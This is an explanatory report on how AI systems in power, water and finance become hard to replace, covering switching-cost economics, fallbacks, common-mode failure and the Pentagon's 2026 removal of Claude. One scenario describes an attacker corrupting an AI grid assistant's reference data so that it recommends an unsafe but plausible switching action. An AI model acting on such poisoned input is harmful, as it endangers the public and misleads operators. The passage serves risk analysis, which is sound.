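# AI systems in critical infrastructure: how they become hard to replace, and what to verify before deployment

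## Where AI is used in critical infrastructure and what lock-in means

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or security. The usual examples are power, water, transport and payments. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a security research survey from Australia's national science agency, adds communications and healthcare. These systems run without pause, much of their equipment is old, a fault in one can spread to others, and their operators get few chances to test anything new.

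Those operators have used some forms of AI for years and are now adding far more capable ones. A new tool is usually easy to remove in its first month. Some years later, once other software, staff habits and safety certificates depend on it, removing it can be harder than putting up with its faults. This is called lock-in, and it is the reason to ask, before installing an AI system, how it could be removed.

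### The layers of an industrial network

Much of the concern is about operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Examples include a power station's control system and, under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, a building's fire controls and electronic door locks. Office IT handles information such as email, invoices and payroll, and work piles up when it fails. An OT failure can cause a tank to overflow or a town to lose power.

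Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table is based on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partners in the US and six other countries.

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
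|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the valves, pumps and switches that move things | Few models run here; the sensors supply the data from which models learn |
| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers, each regulating one process | Local anomaly detection: a small model on the controller picks out abnormal readings |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software through which staff watch one process or production line | Supervisory monitoring: a model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
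| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee the whole site, and "historians", databases of past readings | Maintenance prediction from years of stored data; advice to operators on how to run the plant |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Business planning and workflow; searching combined OT and IT data for threats |

Readings travel up these levels and commands travel down. At a waterworks, a sensor reports the depth of a tank, and a controller starts a pump when the depth falls too low. An operator watches a dozen pumps on a screen. The historian keeps a record that a model can use to estimate which pump will wear out next, and somebody in an office decides how many pumps to buy. People have weeks to notice a model's mistake in the purchasing plan, but a mistake by a model in the controller moves water within seconds.

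The Purdue model fits banks poorly because they have no tanks or valves. But it still matters how far an AI system is from the step that cannot easily be undone, such as a payment leaving an account.

### Advice, action and kinds of model

"AI" in these settings covers several different technologies. A predictive model learns from past data and returns a number or a label, such as the days until a bearing fails or whether a reading is normal. A large language model takes in text and generates text. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An agent is software that takes steps by itself, such as running other programs, often with a language model choosing the steps.

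A 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that infrastructure providers had long used AI to detect malicious activity on their networks, and that generative models and agents were the new development. According to CISA, the older predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the operational technology (OT) network. CISA also warns operators, in nearly absolute terms, against letting language models make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

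How much authority a system has is separate from how sophisticated it is. A very simple model that balances electrical load from inside a controller is acting, while a very powerful language model that summarises repair manuals is only advising. Trouble can grow before any operator knows of it when a system acts. If the system only advises, a person is supposed to catch its errors before they affect the equipment, though this may not happen in practice.

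Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which that person does not help much. A transmission grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendors' advisories. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The employee on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which slows the recovery. None of this requires exotic technology. The scenario suggests that calling a system "advisory" is weak evidence that it is safe or that the operator can manage without it. How often staff overrule the system, and whether they could still reach a decision without it, would be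 better evidence.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI can handle the kinds of uncertainty represented in its training data but struggles with crises and cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off the next. They conclude that AI in infrastructure should have only bounded autonomy. If they are right, the AI is least dependable when a blackout or flood makes it hardest for staff to take over.

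Financial firms are nonetheless moving from AI systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, according to *The Mills Review*, which Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in July 2026. The review predicts that the risk will shift from harm inside one firm to harm across the whole financial system.

### How far adoption has gone

Finance has the most detailed figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank and the FCA of 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators caution that the two groups of respondents differ. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% had deployed some.

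Few of those agents have much freedom. Of the 105 firms, 80% use agents to support decisions, 46% let them carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or plan to in the coming year.

The survey's findings on suppliers are more relevant to lock-in. Third parties provide 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of the systems that firms class as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the reported relationships with such providers, so many of the systems that matter most to these firms probably run on the same few companies' machines.

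American figures are much lower than British ones, with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) putting AI use at 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses in early May 2026, against 19.8% across all sectors. Much of the gap with Britain probably comes from the method. The Census Bureau's survey is nationally representative, includes very small businesses, fewer than a fifth of which use AI, and covers only the past two weeks. The British regulators present their results as evidence about the firms that took part.

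The best recent figures for utilities are European. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utility companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on data from the EU's statistical office. The average for all companies was 20%, up from about 8% in 2023, and transport and storage generally stayed below 12%. These percentages count any use of AI, so a water company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its pumps with a model. Across all sectors, the most common use was analysing text. It would be far more useful to know the share of utilities with AI at Purdue levels 0 to 3, which can't be estimated from the 34% figure.

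### Lock-in and the terms around it

Lock-in occurs when leaving a system is so expensive or disruptive that its users keep it even though a better option exists. The switching cost, S, is everything an operator spends or loses when it moves from one system to another, including retraining, recertification and disruption.

A little algebra makes the definition sharper. Let V be the extra value that the best alternative would bring over its working life, compared with keeping the present system and before counting the cost of the move. An operator that weighs only these two amounts will move when V is greater than S. Lock-in is the case in between:

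0 < V < S

Suppose a utility's forecasting model will waste £2 million more fuel than a rival product would, but switching would cost £5 million. On those numbers, the utility is right to keep the worse model. If anyone made a mistake, it was earlier, in letting S grow without tracking it. A high S is easy to overlook because it does no visible harm while the installed system is also the best one available, but it starts to matter when somebody finds a serious fault.

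Replaceability is broader than switching cost. It means how quickly, cheaply and safely a service can continue without a given AI component, whether or not another AI takes over. A grid operator that could switch models cheaply, but would need six months to do it, still has poor replaceability if its current model fails tonight. It would need a fallback, which is a way to continue the service without the AI component, either manually or with simpler automation.

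People use "lock-in" for two problems that need different remedies. In the first, the operator cannot readily switch to another supplier or model, perhaps because its data are in the vendor's own format. The remedies are open formats, contracts that allow an exit, and a second model that the operator has already tested. In the second, the service can no longer run without some AI in that role. A second supplier would not solve this problem, so the operator needs staff who still practise the manual method, or older automation in working order.

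Either problem can exist without the other. A waterworks might have a single vendor on a very restrictive contract, but a night shift that switches the AI off every month to practise running the plant by hand. Another might have three interchangeable vendors but no staff who can still run the plant manually. It can bargain well over price, but nobody could run the plant if all three products failed together. When several systems fail at once because they share a component or a weakness, this is called a common-mode failure. Thapa and colleagues warn that the chain of data, models, software and cloud services behind AI can create this risk across organisations that otherwise look independent. British finance, for example, relies on a concentrated group of cloud providers, so a firm that changes its model supplier might still depend on the same cloud provider.

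The checks before deployment also include verification, which is checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which is checking that the requirements and the system suit the real task and setting. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification for a waterworks calls for an alarm within ten seconds of a pressure drop, verification means measuring the delay, while validation means asking whether ten seconds is soon enough for those particular pipes and whether the operator on duty can do anything useful with the warning.

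### Why the timing matters

The central claim about lock-in is that remedies cost less before an operator builds AI into its work than afterwards. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make this claim in *Load-Bearing*, a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published on 3 December. They want operators and the US federal and state governments to adopt resilience measures now, before the development of AI models and their spread through infrastructure make it "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene. AI also depends on infrastructure, including data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable an AI tool that engineers need to restore power.

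Their main precedent is the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. CSET drew a similar lesson from the spread of remote monitoring and control. The precedent is fair, but it shows only that late repairs are difficult, not how much cheaper early ones would have been. The record of actual replacements is better evidence for that.

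Pendleton and colleagues also argue that the stakes are higher in utilities than in banks, because a failed control system may cut off the water supply, while a failed bank model may result in a needless fraud alert. This comparison holds for a single alert at a single bank, but less well for a payment network or for a fault in a model that many banks rent from the same supplier.

Acting early also has a drawback. Operators know least about how a system will fail before they deploy it, so some of their precautions will address faults that never appear. That is a reason to prefer precautions that work whatever the fault is, such as a manual mode that staff have practised or data that another product can read. In British finance, at least, there still seems to be time to take them, because so few firms let agents act freely or handle payments.

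## Why a system becomes costly to replace

An AI system can become very hard to replace through ordinary use, even if nobody makes a bad decision. Staff connect other software to it, learn its quirks, get it approved, and stop practising the work it took over.

### Increasing returns to adoption

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them. Suppliers learn from failures in the field, engineers train on the popular product, and other firms build equipment to fit it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that increasing returns can let small early accidents leave a whole market with a technology that isn't the best one.

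A 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out Arthur's model. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they also benefit from every earlier adoption of whichever one they choose. Consider a buyer who prefers B by an amount d and gains g from each earlier adoption. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, this buyer will choose A anyway when

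g × (n_A − n_B) > d

With d at 10 and g at 0.5, A needs a lead of more than 20 before everybody buys it. Until one technology passes its threshold, A's lead rises or falls by one with each new buyer, depending on the buyer's type. Eventually one technology passes its threshold by chance, and from then on everybody buys it, even if the other improves slightly.

Arthur's model describes a market, but it is also relevant to a single operator's S. Once most of a sector has chosen one supplier, that supplier has the trained engineers and the record of past faults, and an operator that leaves has to manage without them. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for the classic examples. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. Two water companies, by contrast, can run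 different models without affecting each other. Neighbouring grid operators are more like the railways if their systems exchange forecasts automatically.

### Investment that suits only one supplier

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics, traces switching costs to investments that are specific to a buyer's current seller and would have to be repeated for a new one. The investment may be equipment, a working relationship or time spent learning the product. For an AI system, it might include converting twenty years of sensor records into the vendor's format, or adjusting alarm thresholds until the night shift stops ignoring the alarms.

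They distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A buyer pays a learning cost only the first time it switches to a product, but pays a transactional cost, such as that of returning rented equipment and renting from another supplier, every time it switches. An operator that has trained its staff on a second product has therefore already paid part of S, although this training goes out of date as AI suppliers change their models.

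Suppliers know about switching costs and set their prices accordingly. In the simplest model, supplying a customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching suppliers costs the customer S. The incumbent can charge just under c₂ + S in the second period, because the customer would pay c₂ + S in total to switch to a rival charging c₂. Sellers foresee this profit and compete for the customer at the start, which pushes the first price down to c₁ − S. If supply costs 20 in each period and S is 5, the customer pays 15 and then 25. The total is 40, the same as it would be with no switching cost.

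So lock-in does a buyer no financial harm in this model, though Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well. In infrastructure, the early discount compensates the operator for higher prices later, but it doesn't compensate the public for a fault that stays in service because S is high.

Direct measurements of switching costs are fairly scarce. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study in which Greenstein found, after controlling for other influences, that US federal agencies in the 1970s tended to buy mainframe computers from their existing vendor. They also cite an estimate that switching costs for Norwegian bank loans were about 4% of the loan. They caution that "lock-in is seldom absolute".

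### Entanglement in software

Learned models are difficult to replace partly because their parts are hard to change separately, a problem that older software has to a much smaller degree. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from experience at Google. Engineers normally divide a program into parts so that they can change one without disturbing the others. A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so a change in one can alter the weight the model gives to every other. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle: "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

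Suppose a waterworks uses a model to predict burst pipes from pressure, flow and temperature. Engineers install more accurate pressure sensors, and the model's predictions get worse because it had learned to allow for the old sensors' errors. They retrain it, which slightly changes what a score of 0.7 means. The maintenance department's software still sends out a crew whenever the score passes 0.7, so it starts sending crews out too often.

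The team that runs the model may not know that the maintenance software uses its scores. Sculley and colleagues call such software an undeclared consumer. They also describe correction cascades, in which engineers adapt a model to a slightly different task by training a second model to correct its output. The second model depends on the first one's errors, so fixing those errors can make the combined result worse.

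Much of the cost is in glue code, the supporting software that carries data into and out of a general-purpose package. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that a mature system may be 95% glue code and only 5% machine learning. Because the glue code fits one particular package, even testing an alternative can become prohibitively expensive. The switching cost S can therefore be very large even when the model itself is cheap and has several good competitors.

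The 2015 paper predates today's language models, but the problem it described persists. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement, along with hidden dependencies that arise when teams reuse AI components without registering them. Agents extend the problem. According to *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026), a model's output can now trigger actions in other systems and write to a stored memory that later steps rely on. A replacement model may then inherit notes written by the old model.

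Language models also depend on prompts, the written instructions that engineers refine until a particular model behaves well. Experiments disagree about how well these survive a change of model:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tried prompts tuned for one model on another, using chess puzzles. Of 49 pairs of models, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same.
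- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports mostly neutral or negative results on a language-reasoning test, with an average loss of 1.4% in accuracy.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually did work on other models, but at one setting the prompt from one of the six models worked on none of the other five.

None of these tasks resembles running a power grid. Still, the results suggest that a new model will often do tolerably well with the old prompt, and that an operator has to test again to find out whether its own case is an exception.

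### Recertification

In regulated work, approval depends on evidence about a particular system in a particular setting. A replacement needs its own evidence, and entanglement makes that harder to gather because the effects of a change can spread, so an assessor can't limit the checks to the part that changed.

The cost of replacing a system grows as the operator extends it to new sites and functions, each with its own approval. The installed system also builds up a service record. After it has run for five winters, an assessor knows how it behaves in a severe frost, but has only test results for a replacement. The assessor is right to value this record, but it favours the installed system even when a rival is safer.

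However, repairing the faulty system may also require a new approval, especially if the repair means retraining the model. If the operator would have to recertify either way, only the extra work needed for a new system counts against replacement.

### Teams that no longer exist

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on British financial firms, sorts AI dependencies by what would happen if the AI were lost. A dependency is substitutable if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort and delay, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and irreducible if neither is possible.

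A dependency can become irreducible without any change to the AI. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a learned model. The firm can go back to the old rules engine as long as it still works, but loses that option when it decommissions the engine, perhaps to save on maintenance. Another firm introduces a customer-service assistant and keeps a staffed contact centre as a fallback. Each round of job cuts at the centre saves money but leaves it less able to take over from the assistant. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the documents still list it but the manual process no longer exists.

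Operators often buy AI in large part to save on staff, so an operator that keeps its manual team gives up some of the promised return. This makes the manual team one of the easiest precautions to cut.

Even a team that stays on can lose the ability to take over from an automated system. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a warning about this from Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The first people to supervise an automated system used to do the job by hand, and they rely on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Researchers have since begun to measure such losses, notably in medicine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) also raises the possibility that designers of AI-run industrial control systems will leave out the human interface. An organization that wanted to return to manual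 control would then have to build an interface before it could train anyone to use it.

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and leaves society vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They say it is already emerging at the individual, societal and national levels, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They support this with detailed scenarios, which can show how a dependency might escalate but can't establish how common it is. Their definition is narrower than the economists' because it leaves out a utility that could run by hand but can't afford to change vendors.

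### When many operators share one provider

An operator's S also depends on what other operators have bought. If a hundred utilities rent the same model and it develops a serious fault, they will all want the same rival product, specialist engineers and assessors in the same month. A switch that would take one utility six months on its own could then take much longer. No utility can see this risk from its own accounts. Shelby makes a similar point about finance, where a firm can assess its own ability to switch but can't observe how many others depend on the same provider.

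Utilities that share an AI system can also fail together because of a single fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish this common-mode failure from propagation, in which the failure of one service brings down another, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks. If a faulty update makes ten utilities fail on the same morning, that is a common-mode failure, even if none of them affected any other.

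Suppose each of ten utilities has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. If the failures can come only from one component that all ten share, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, so a regulator that tracks only averages would miss the difference.

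The mechanisms need different remedies. Using different models reduces common-mode failure, but a waterworks with no backup generator still loses power if the grid fails. A generator limits that propagation but doesn't protect against a fault in the waterworks' own model.

Neither mechanism is enough to support a claim of catastrophe. Anyone making such a claim has to explain how many services would fail, for how long, and why neither the fallbacks nor the people restoring service could contain the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki set a higher standard for claims about human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Every step from the first fault to the final outcome needs its own evidence, including the step at which recovery becomes impossible, and a society's failure to recover within some period doesn't prove that it never will. They offer no probability for any of this. A shared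 model that stopped payments across a continent for a week would do enormous harm but fall far short of their standard.

### When to replace a flawed system

Suppose a fault costs an operator L a year, the system has n years of service left, and a replacement would end the loss. Money lost in the future counts for less than money lost today, so the operator can't simply multiply L by n. It uses an annuity factor, which is the present value of losing 1 a year for n years at a discount rate r:

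A = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

The operator should replace the system when L × A > S. This is the earlier switching condition, V > S, applied to an alternative whose only advantage is that it lacks the fault.

In an invented example, a grid operator's forecasting model makes errors that cost £4 million a year. The discount rate is 5%.

| | Now | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Years of service left | 10 | 8 |
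| Annuity factor | 7.72 | 6.46 |
| Value of the remaining loss | £30.9 million | £25.9 million |
| Switching cost, S | £28 million | £45 million |
| Better choice | Replace | Keep the fault |
| Smallest yearly loss that would justify replacement | £3.6 million | £7.0 million |

Replacing the model at first saves the operator a net £2.9 million. Two years later, replacement would cost more than it saves. The replacement cost, S, has risen because more software is attached to the model and fewer people remember the old method. There are also only eight years of losses left to avoid, so the operator would keep the faulty model even if S had stayed at £28 million. For a system with no planned end date, the growth in S would determine whether replacement was worthwhile.

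The last row is the most relevant to safety. The operator would at first tolerate a fault costing up to £3.6 million a year, and two years later it will tolerate one costing almost twice as much, even though nobody at the company has become more careless.

The rule depends on the estimate of L, which can be poor. For a rare accident, L is the yearly probability times the damage, so a 1% chance of a £400 million accident also comes to £4 million a year. If the true probability is 2%, L is actually £8 million a year. Losses from some faults are also hard to detect. Shelby describes a credit model that answers every application on time while its decisions slowly get worse, because the applicants have changed since it was trained. Monitoring that checks only whether the service is running would report no loss.

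The result also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the grid operator's errors cost its customers another £5 million a year, the total remaining loss after two years is worth £58.2 million, which exceeds the £45 million switching cost. Society would then gain from replacing the system, but the operator would reject the replacement if it counted only its own losses.

### The economists who doubt it

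Liebowitz and Margolis have argued since 1990 that harmful lock-in is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they accept that early choices constrain later ones but dispute that the result is usually a mistake. A firm that keeps an old machine because a better one wouldn't repay its cost is behaving sensibly. So is a firm whose choice looked best at the time but turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known. In their view, a market failure requires an error that somebody could have recognised and avoided by some workable arrangement.

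Liebowitz and Margolis also criticise Arthur's model using his own numbers. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so everybody chooses A, although B would be better once enough people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could profit by subsidising early adopters. They apply the same payoffs to two competing locations, assuming that 100 firms eventually arrive. The owner of the better site could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, and the owner of the other only 1,450. Arthur excludes this possibility in his 1983 model by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or can manipulate their prices.

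Liebowitz and Margolis's best historical case is the video recorder, where an early lead did not save the product that buyers liked less. They point out that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, then lost it to VHS within months because VHS tapes could record for longer and customers cared about that. This contradicts the common account that VHS won despite being the inferior product.

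*Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes Dan Bogart's review of Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges. Bogart reads the history as disproving the extreme view that the participants had perfect foresight, but also as showing that they understood the feedback and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. Whether the outcome was efficient remains uncertain.

The critics are right that if the grid operator above discovered the fault only in the second year, keeping the model is the correct decision and there was no avoidable error. Operators will often discover faults this late, because they know least about a technology when it is easiest to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A high S in an old system is therefore not proof of mismanagement.

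Their optimism is harder to apply to infrastructure, because it relies on somebody being able to profit from correcting the error. A rival vendor might well pay for new software and training to win a customer, but paying for a safety assessment won't shorten it, and a household that suffers from its water company's mistakes usually can't switch to another. When customers bear the losses but the operator decides whether to replace the system, an avoidable error can last for years. The argument for keeping S low holds whichever side is right. Even a fault that the operator is right to leave in place still affects the water supply, and a lower S would have made it worth fixing.

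### What coding agents can and can't make cheaper

A newer objection is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, will make systems easy to replace. If most of a system is glue code and an agent can rewrite that code in days, S should fall sharply.

Agents will probably greatly reduce the software work of replacing a system, because they can convert data formats, rebuild connections and search a company's code for undeclared consumers. Researchers have also automated some of the work of adapting prompts to a new model. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes a method that starts from an expert's prompt for the old model and revises it to fix the new model's errors, while protecting the instructions that still work. *Don't Start Over* (2026) deals with personalised prompts made of learned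 numbers, which a different model can't use. Its method trains a small translator between the two models, without changing the old prompts or the new model.

Frequent practice also helps. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, reports that the retirement of proprietary models forces a migration roughly every 12 months. The team developed a framework to make these migrations faster and cheaper. But even for this product, where a wrong answer can't cause a flood, much of the difficulty is in checking whether answers stay as good for existing customers, whether the new model is fast enough in each region, and whether a disappointing result comes from the model or from a prompt written for its predecessor.

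How much agents reduce S depends on its make-up. Suppose the grid operator's £45 million divides as follows, and agents cut the software work by four-fifths.

| Part of S (invented figures) | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Software, prompts and data connections | £20 million | £4 million |
| Testing and recertification | £10 million | £10 million |
| Retraining staff and rebuilding the manual team | £8 million | £8 million |
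| Disruption during the changeover | £7 million | £7 million |
| Total | £45 million | £29 million |

The saving is £16 million, but the operator still leaves the fault in place because the remaining loss is worth only £25.9 million. If agents also halved the cost of testing and recertification, S would fall to £24 million, which is less than that loss, and replacement would be worthwhile. The objection therefore depends largely on whether agents can speed up producing the evidence. They can write test cases, run simulations and draft the documents. But an operator that needs to watch the new system through a winter peak still has to wait for winter, and an assessor still has to be persuaded. Rebuilding a team that can run a plant by hand also takes practice on the plant. Actual removals, such as the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude, are a better guide to these proportions than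 invented figures.

Agents may also raise S. They make it easier to connect systems, which can simplify a migration but also makes it easier to add new uses for a model. A company that can add one in an afternoon will probably add many, some of them undeclared. If the agent meant to carry out the migration runs on the same provider's model as the failed system, the operator may lose both at once.

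## What replacement has taken in practice

In 2026 the US Defense Department moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic's model Claude in under seven months, according to the official in charge. The UK Post Office has spent far longer trying to replace Horizon, a non-AI accounting system whose faults a court confirmed in 2019. Horizon is an unusually well-documented case of a system that stayed in use long after people knew it was faulty.

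### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Claude reached the military's classified networks in 2024 through companies that the Pentagon already used. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, describes how a collaboration with Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir made Claude the first frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) on those networks.

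Amazon also helps explain why Claude had no frontier rival there. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) cites a defence official who said Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplied the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. Google ran its models on its own cloud, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft's. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave another reason in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded", while its rivals had done less to place their own engineers with customers.

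In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But in February 2026 the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). If Anthropic's Claude had failed that month, none of the other three companies would have been ready to take over its classified work.

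Senior officials noticed this dependence late. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Michael took it as a warning that the military could lose access in the middle of a fight, and told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that there was no alternative. The Pentagon also didn't know how far the dependence went. Defense One reported in February that the Pentagon was still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products.

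### The order and its deadline

A contract dispute caused the removal. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk".

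The case therefore shows how much work switching takes, but not how hard it is to recover from a fault. Claude kept working during the changeover, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. An operator that finds a dangerous error in a model might have to turn it off before looking for a replacement.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the supply-chain designation as unlawful retaliation. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

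The deadline for removing Anthropic's technology moved twice. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. Her memo, which CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made public, also covered contractors' work for the department. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September.

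Davies left units a way to keep using Claude beyond the six-month ramp-down. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), a unit could seek an exemption for mission-critical work if it had no viable alternative and submitted a plan to reduce the risk. The department had called Claude an unacceptable risk, but it evidently expected that losing Claude could sometimes be worse.

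Much of the 180 days passed before the people using the software received formal instructions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force issued its own version of the order, less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, though some had heard earlier. It wanted them to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products completely by 1 September.

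Making that list took substantial work because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor might not know that an application it had bought sent its questions to Claude. Such applications are the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described at Google, but here they were spread across many companies.

### Minutes for the model, months for the rest

Estimates of the time needed ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mainly because they referred to different tasks:

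- Installing another model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which cites a source close to Palantir on how simple the swap is.
- Just starting to move off the tools in use for operations in Iran would take more than a month, said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
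- Regaining such a powerful tool on classified networks could take three months or longer, and replacing the capability 12 months or longer, according to Defense One's unnamed sources.
- Certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months, said Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, in a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March.

The longer estimates covered everything people had built around the model. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Other developers stood to lose agents they had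 built to search large amounts of data. Operators would also have to reconfigure the data going into the models, work out again how to share it with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the new models behaved as expected.

In the meantime, some staff went back to doing the work by hand. One official told Reuters that people were using Microsoft Excel for tasks Claude had done before, such as searching large datasets. This was slow, but it was possible partly because the military had used Claude for only about two years, so many people could still do the job without it.

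Users also had to unlearn habits. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that people would go on checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones. If so, more errors could go unnoticed at first, even with a new model just as accurate as the old one.

Some staff delayed the change on purpose. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues as "slow-rolling" it because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Waiting made some sense, because a settlement or a court ruling could have made the work of those who switched early pointless. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. An operator replacing a model that it knows to be dangerous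 would have less reason to wait.

### How far the removal got

New suppliers signed agreements quickly, but their products took longer to reach users. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban. On 1 May the Pentagon made agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In February a defence official had expected more frontier models to be widely available before the summer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal. ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini there until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

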